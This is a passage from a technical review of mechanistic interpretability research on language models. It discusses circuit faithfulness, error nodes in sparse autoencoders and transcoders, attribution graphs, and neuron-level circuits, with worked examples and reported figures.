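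Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example with two or three people in the indirect-object sentence, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but 0.27 on recalling the eighth object.

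On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred both ways. On repeated sequences, which models handle mainly with induction heads, all nine pairs across the three models transferred both ways. This fits the view that simple copying has a more uniform mechanism, though the study included only three variants of the repeated-sequence task.

The failure count is somewhat strict because it includes any shortfall larger than the sampling noise. Many of the circuits still overlapped considerably. Even pairs that failed in both directions typically shared 45% of the connections found in either circuit, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions.

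### Why whole MLP layers say little about a task

Adding MLPs to a circuit as single nodes makes a faithfulness test fairer, but it doesn't necessarily reveal much about the task. Li and Subramani tested whether the same parts of a circuit matter from prompt to prompt (consistency) and whether those parts matter more for the circuit's own task than for others (specificity). They compared circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers with circuits of individual MLP neurons, using two automated methods to score each part's importance.

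Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across a task's prompts but barely specific to the task. Depending on the method, a median of 89% or 78% of a prompt's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half the prompts for the task. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit, but by only 0.7 percentage points with one method and 5.4 with the other.

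Neurons showed the reverse pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons did far more damage than ablating another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons in a prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half the prompts.

Whole MLP layers explain much of this difference. They make up about 4% of the nodes in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit, and with one method they make up over 93% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. The circuits for different tasks contain largely the same MLP layers, so a layer that matters for addition probably matters for answering science questions too. The computation that distinguishes the tasks must therefore happen largely inside these layers.

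The parts included in a circuit depended more on the search method than on the task. On average, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of the parts found in either one. With the method that uses integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a score that goes from far below 100% to far above it as the circuit grows. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B a list of sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for food and "bar" for animals, and then a new sentence to label. On their account, heads in the middle layers store each sentence's category at its label, and later heads look up the labels whose category matches the new sentence. Another group of heads, which they call brakes, pushes against the most recent label.

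Their main score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. To test the circuit, they kept a set of named heads at the last position and replaced the outputs of all the other heads there with those from another prompt. The faithfulness figures in this table apply the normalised formula to their margins:

| Heads kept | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Faithfulness | Margin, "zorp" and "quil" | Faithfulness |
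|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 100% | 1.14 | 100% |
| 79 | 0.27 | 59% | 0.67 | 51% |
| 189 | 1.44 | 229% | 2.40 | 233% |
| None | −0.14 | 0% | 0.19 | 0% |

Gao and Gao report that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin for both pairs of labels. Dividing the margins without subtracting a baseline gives 49% for "foo" and "bar" and 59% for "zorp" and "quil". The normalised formula reverses this order, so which pair the circuit explains better depends on the baseline.

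The 189 heads do much better than the intact model because many of the heads outside the set suppress the right label. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. It contains enough to produce the right label, but completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense requires everything the model uses, including components that suppress it. The larger circuit's score is further from 100% than the smaller one's, so it matches the model less well by that measure.

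The replacement values made an even bigger difference. In an early version of the test, the replacement outputs for "foo" and "bar" came from the same sentences with the other pair of made-up labels. Those prompts called for the equivalent answer, so the replacements could pass on helpful information. With 79 heads, the margin was 1.04 instead of 0.27, which would have made the circuit look almost twice as good as the model instead of half as good. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text as replacements, an earlier set of 67 heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* had already found sensitivity to such choices.

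The test also left much of the model running. It replaced heads only at the last position, so the model built its representations of the earlier sentences and labels as usual. Gao and Gao's circuit includes the late MLPs, but the other MLPs appear to have kept running too, because the test replaced only heads.

In a separate experiment on prompts about natural categories, removing those other MLPs reduced the margin by 1.1 nats with arbitrary labels and by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". Qwen3-4B's intact margins on these prompts were about 1.6 and 5.4 nats, so the loss would be roughly 70% in both cases. Gao and Gao conclude that the part of the answer that depends on the label words' meaning lies outside their circuit. Arbitrary labels have no such meaning, so what these MLPs contribute with them remains unexplained.

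## Error nodes: counting the MLP computation that learned features miss

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to measure what an analysis of MLPs leaves out. They keep the part of an activation that the features miss as an error node in the circuit, and measure how much the model depends on it.

### An activation as features plus an error

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. They trained one for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each autoencoder writes an activation $x$ as

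$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error. There are 64 times as many features as numbers in the activation. Training makes the error small but also penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at once (between 5 and 160 on average for the MLP outputs).

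In an invented example, the activation is $(3, 0.9, 0.4)$ and the dictionary has the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. With activities of 2.4 and 1, the two features add up to $(3, 0.8, 0)$, and the error is $(0, 0.1, 0.4)$. The error has under 2% of the activation's squared length, but a later neuron that reads only the third number would get all of its input from the error.

The same thing can happen in a real model. The autoencoder for MLP 2 in Pythia-70M explained 99% of the variance in that layer's output, more than for any other MLP, but the model's loss rose by 0.11 when Marks and colleagues replaced the output with the reconstruction. For MLP 1, the autoencoder explained only 85% of the variance, but the loss rose by 0.06. The share of variance in the error is therefore a poor guide to how much the loss rises when the error is left out.

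Marks and colleagues treat the features and the error as separate nodes, which together reproduce the original activation. They estimate each node's effect on the task from gradients and keep those whose effect exceeds a threshold. An error node can therefore enter the circuit like any feature, though nobody knows what it represents.

### With and without the error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested these circuits on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". From layer 2 onward, they replaced every node outside the circuit with its average value, so the first two of the model's six MLPs ran normally.

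Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. This comparison somewhat favours the features, because a feature node is one number, while an error node is a whole vector. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing all of them, including those in the residual stream, severely damaged the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. They removed these two together, so there is no separate figure for the MLPs.

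Their measurements of the autoencoders suggest why the residual stream matters so much:

| What the reconstruction replaces, in one layer | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

Everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through the residual stream, whereas information can bypass any single MLP. Errors in the residual stream can therefore include the output of earlier MLP computation. Counting only the MLP error nodes would miss this, so the milder damage from removing them isn't an upper limit on how much MLP computation the features miss.

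In the reverse test, ablating a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error left in place. The errors can't produce the right verb by themselves, but many of the features don't work without them.

A circuit small enough to read explains much less of the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues labelled every feature in an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause begins, and later ones promote the matching verb form. These labels outline the mechanism convincingly, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

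### From features of the output to a copy of the computation

Finding a feature in an MLP's output also doesn't explain how the MLP computed it. Suppose an output feature is active on a surname, and patching shows that, on that prompt, it depends on an input feature for Polish surnames. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the output feature, or whether Polish ones always do. The connection between the two features runs through thousands of neurons, and its strength changes with the neurons' inputs.

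A transcoder replaces those neurons. It has the same form as an MLP but is much wider:

$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, and training penalises active features. Each feature has one input direction and one output direction, so the possible connections between features are the fixed weight products described earlier. Researchers can inspect these without choosing a prompt.

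*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. With the same number of active features, replacing an MLP with its transcoder raised the model's loss no more than using an autoencoder's reconstruction did, and sometimes less. The researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders, which may have helped. They also inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a recognisable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

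In another test, they had to work out what a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small responds to without seeing any text that activated it. They traced its inputs to a semicolon, an opening bracket, a surname and a year, and guessed that the feature marks semicolons in lists of academic citations. The text confirmed the guess. Their prediction is better evidence than a plausible label for examples they had already seen, because it could have been wrong.

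### MLP 10 through a transcoder

The researchers then returned to the year task, where Hanna and colleagues had found a rough version of greater-than in ten neurons of MLP 10. They used 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each value of YY from 00 to 99, and replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder.

The three features whose activity varied most between prompts each respond to start years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow. The transcoder adds to the neuron analysis, which showed what each neuron writes but not why it is active for some years and not others. The transcoder's weights show which two-digit tokens activate each feature when head 9.1 copies them to the end of the prompt.

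The researchers ranked the transcoder's features and MLP 10's neurons by how much they varied, kept the top $k$ of each and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, and the transcoder lost its advantage. Without that feature, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to do the same. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original MLP.

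The troublesome feature raises all years about equally, which the researchers suggest might explain the drop. This can't be the whole explanation. If $V$ and $I$ are the weights that the final softmax gives to valid and invalid years, and $O$ is the weight of all other tokens, the score is

$$\frac{V-I}{V+I+O}.$$

Multiplying $V$ and $I$ by the same factor greater than 1 makes a positive score larger, so the feature must also do something else. Its output may lengthen the residual stream, so that the final normalisation shrinks the differences between years. Whatever the cause, dropping the 24th feature by hand makes the account simpler than the transcoder it describes.

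### Attribution graphs and their two scores

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to extend this approach to whole models. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same signal, one feature can represent all of their contributions.

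Replacing every MLP with these features gives a replacement model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. To study one prompt, the researchers add back the error at each layer and token position, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The resulting model matches the original on that prompt, and its features affect one another linearly. An attribution graph shows how much each feature, input token and error node contributes to later features and to the output.

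An error node in such a graph has connections to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so any path traced back from the answer ends when it reaches one. The researchers summarise this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that travels from the input tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

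Suppose the answer gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from the input tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$, the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. The completeness score is higher because it counts the step from the feature to the answer as explained even where the feature's own input comes from an error node.

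The replacement score can be low even if errors contribute little at each step. If 10% of the input at each step comes from errors, a five-step path retains $0.9^5$, or 59%. Deep computations therefore tend to look less well explained than shallow ones, so comparisons between tasks on this score should account for how many steps each task requires.

### What the graphs show about addition

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the addition features that the Anthropic team found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller, 18-layer model. Some respond to the last digit of the sum, such as one that is active whenever the sum ends in 5. Others depend on the tens digit or the sum's approximate size. These features closely resemble the mixture of rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in the neurons of Llama3-8B.

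The graphs contain more of the mechanism than a list of heads, since they connect the features for the two numbers to those for the result. But because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs can't explain why a head attended to one of the numbers, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later partly addressed. The error nodes don't capture this gap, because a frozen pattern is exactly right on the prompt it came from. Both scores could therefore reach 100% even if the graphs didn't explain where any head attends.

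### What the error contains

Calling the error "unexplained computation" assumes it contains something meaningful. The error has at least three possible sources: ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn, structure that no sparse sum of features can express, and mistakes the autoencoder makes about features it already has.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 247,000 activations to fit the linear map that best predicts each activation's error. If the dictionary lacks a feature for legal language, for example, a linear map can often recover that feature from the activation and so predict its share of the error. It can't predict errors that depend nonlinearly on the activation.

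Across autoencoders, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with another linear map explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance in most cases. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The error is therefore not just random noise.

Engels and colleagues call the part that the linear map misses "nonlinear error", and several tests suggest that it differs from the rest:

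- **Scale:** In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, if the number of active features stayed the same. The linear part shrank.
- **New dictionaries:** They trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.
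- **A better encoder:** They kept the dictionary but used a slower and more accurate method to choose which features should be active. This reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

The differences between the new dictionaries are modest. The constant level of nonlinear error is better evidence that this error contains something other than features that a bigger dictionary would learn, although it is an extrapolation from existing autoencoders and didn't hold in every layer. The better encoder removed some of the method's mistakes, but it used the old dictionary, so it couldn't correct poorly chosen directions.

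Both parts affect the model's predictions, including the part that is hardest to explain. Engels and colleagues added each one back to the reconstruction in turn, and each restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

The outputs of autoencoders on earlier components predicted up to about 10% of the total error. Some of the apparent error in one layer thus comes from features that researchers have already identified in another. They could use this to shrink a circuit's error nodes, though most of the error would remain.

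These experiments measured errors in reconstructing activations, so their percentages don't carry over to transcoders, which imitate MLPs. If the same test showed that a linear map of the MLP's input predicted most of a transcoder's error, a linear path added beside the transcoder would capture that part. Only the rest would be nonlinear computation that the features missed. An error node that combines the two may therefore greatly overstate how much nonlinear computation is missing.

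### A small error doesn't guarantee the same computation

A transcoder could also have no error at all and still work differently from the MLP. Training compares only their outputs on ordinary text. Take the neuron from the earlier example that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are always 0 or 1, and a feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a+2b-3)$ in its place:

| $a$ | $b$ | Neuron | Feature |
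|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first four rows cover all the text, so the error is always zero. The last row shows the effect of mean-ablating the component that writes $b$, if $b$ is 1 on half the prompts. The model's neuron falls to 0.5, but the feature predicts 0. An attribution graph with perfect scores would therefore mispredict the ablation's effect.

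The penalty on active features makes such differences more likely, because the MLP was trained without one. In the models that add modulo 59, for example, about half of the neurons for each frequency are active at any time, and their sum approximates an integral. A transcoder that can use only a few features would probably have to produce the sum in another way. An analyst could then understand the transcoder completely without discovering the integral.

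The usual test puts the transcoder into the model and measures the loss on ordinary text. This can't distinguish a transcoder that has captured the MLP's mechanism from one that only matches its outputs on that text. Researchers would also need to change a feature's inputs to values that don't occur in the text, make the same change in the original model, and compare the results. Agreement on many such changes would be evidence that the transcoder has captured the mechanism.

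### Circuits of the MLP's own neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by using the neurons themselves instead of learned features. The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the layer's output, so there is no error node.

Researchers had mostly given up on neuron circuits because they seemed too large. Marks and colleagues, for example, needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the performance on subject–verb agreement. But they used "neuron" for any single number in an activation, including the numbers in an MLP's output, after $W_{out}$ has mixed the neurons together. The nonlinear function acts separately on each number before $W_{out}$, which gives those numbers individual roles that the numbers after $W_{out}$ lack.

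Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from neuron activations, before $W_{out}$, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, after it. They also switched to a different method for ranking neurons, RelP, which freezes the normalisation factors, the attention patterns and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values on the prompt, then calculates each neuron's contribution to the output.

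With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons kept almost all of the model's performance when the other neurons were replaced with their averages, and ablating the circuit removed almost all of it. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. Circuits of autoencoder features needed a similar number of nodes. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits of neurons were also much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs.

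This is strong evidence that researchers don't need learned features to get a small circuit, at least for this task. But the test is easier than a test of a whole mechanism, because the circuits and ablations include only MLP neurons, and the attention heads appear to run normally. The sentences also follow fixed templates, and the neuron circuits Li and Subramani found on other tasks varied widely from prompt to prompt.

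Connections are harder to reduce than nodes. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram, even if every connection is correct.

### What a neuron's name leaves unexplained

Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the feature groups the Anthropic team had found in Claude for the same question.

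They tested the groups by scaling the neurons' activations up or down. Five of the six changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their label, but the "state" group did not. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. One neuron in layer 23, labelled as responding to "is" in text about state capitals, could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

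The labels for these 23 neurons are useful, but the explanation doesn't cover the other 234 neurons in the circuit. Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, because they seemed to carry no information specific to the task. That may be true, but a component that does the same thing on every prompt can still be necessary, as the comparison of zero and mean ablation showed. A circuit without an error node can therefore still omit computation, because researchers choose which nodes to leave out.

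The addition experiment shows how misleading a label can be. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they looked for neurons that contributed to the answer when the sum ended in that digit and not otherwise. They measured this with a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance:

| Neuron | Sums it separates from the rest | Score | Automatic description |
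|---|---|---|---|
| 10677 in layer 21 | Ending in 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| 10436 in layer 28 | Ending in 7 | 0.990 | Years, in text about US presidents or history |
| 10278 in layer 28 | Ending in 5 | 0.995 | Responding to numerical information |

A language model wrote the descriptions after seeing text on which each neuron was most active. The same neuron can do different things in different contexts, so the descriptions may be accurate for that text. But anyone who used them to interpret the addition circuit would conclude that it contains a neuron for the word "and", and would miss what that neuron contributes to the sum.

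Even the better label, "sums ending in 1", is ambiguous, because the score uses each neuron's contribution to the top answers, which depends both on how active the neuron is and on which answers it promotes. A neuron that detects sums ending in 1, and so does part of the arithmetic, would score highly. A neuron that is active on every sum and always promotes numbers ending in 1 could also score highly, because its contribution counts only when such a number is among the top answers. This second neuron would only help to write out a result computed elsewhere. Comparing the neurons' activations on sums with different last digits would distinguish the two.

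Arora and colleagues found some evidence that these patterns reflect decimal addition and aren't accidents of searching through many neurons. They looked for neurons that separate sums by their remainder after division by a given number. They found one neuron each for 2 and 5, which divide 10 evenly, but none with a score far from chance for 3, 7 or 9.

Tracing a neuron's inputs should show why it responds to 47 + 34 and 20 + 1 but not to 47 + 38. RelP can identify which earlier neurons contribute on each prompt, but it freezes part of every neuron's nonlinear function. As with any frozen neuron, the connections then show which signals passed through the neuron on that prompt, but not why they passed through.
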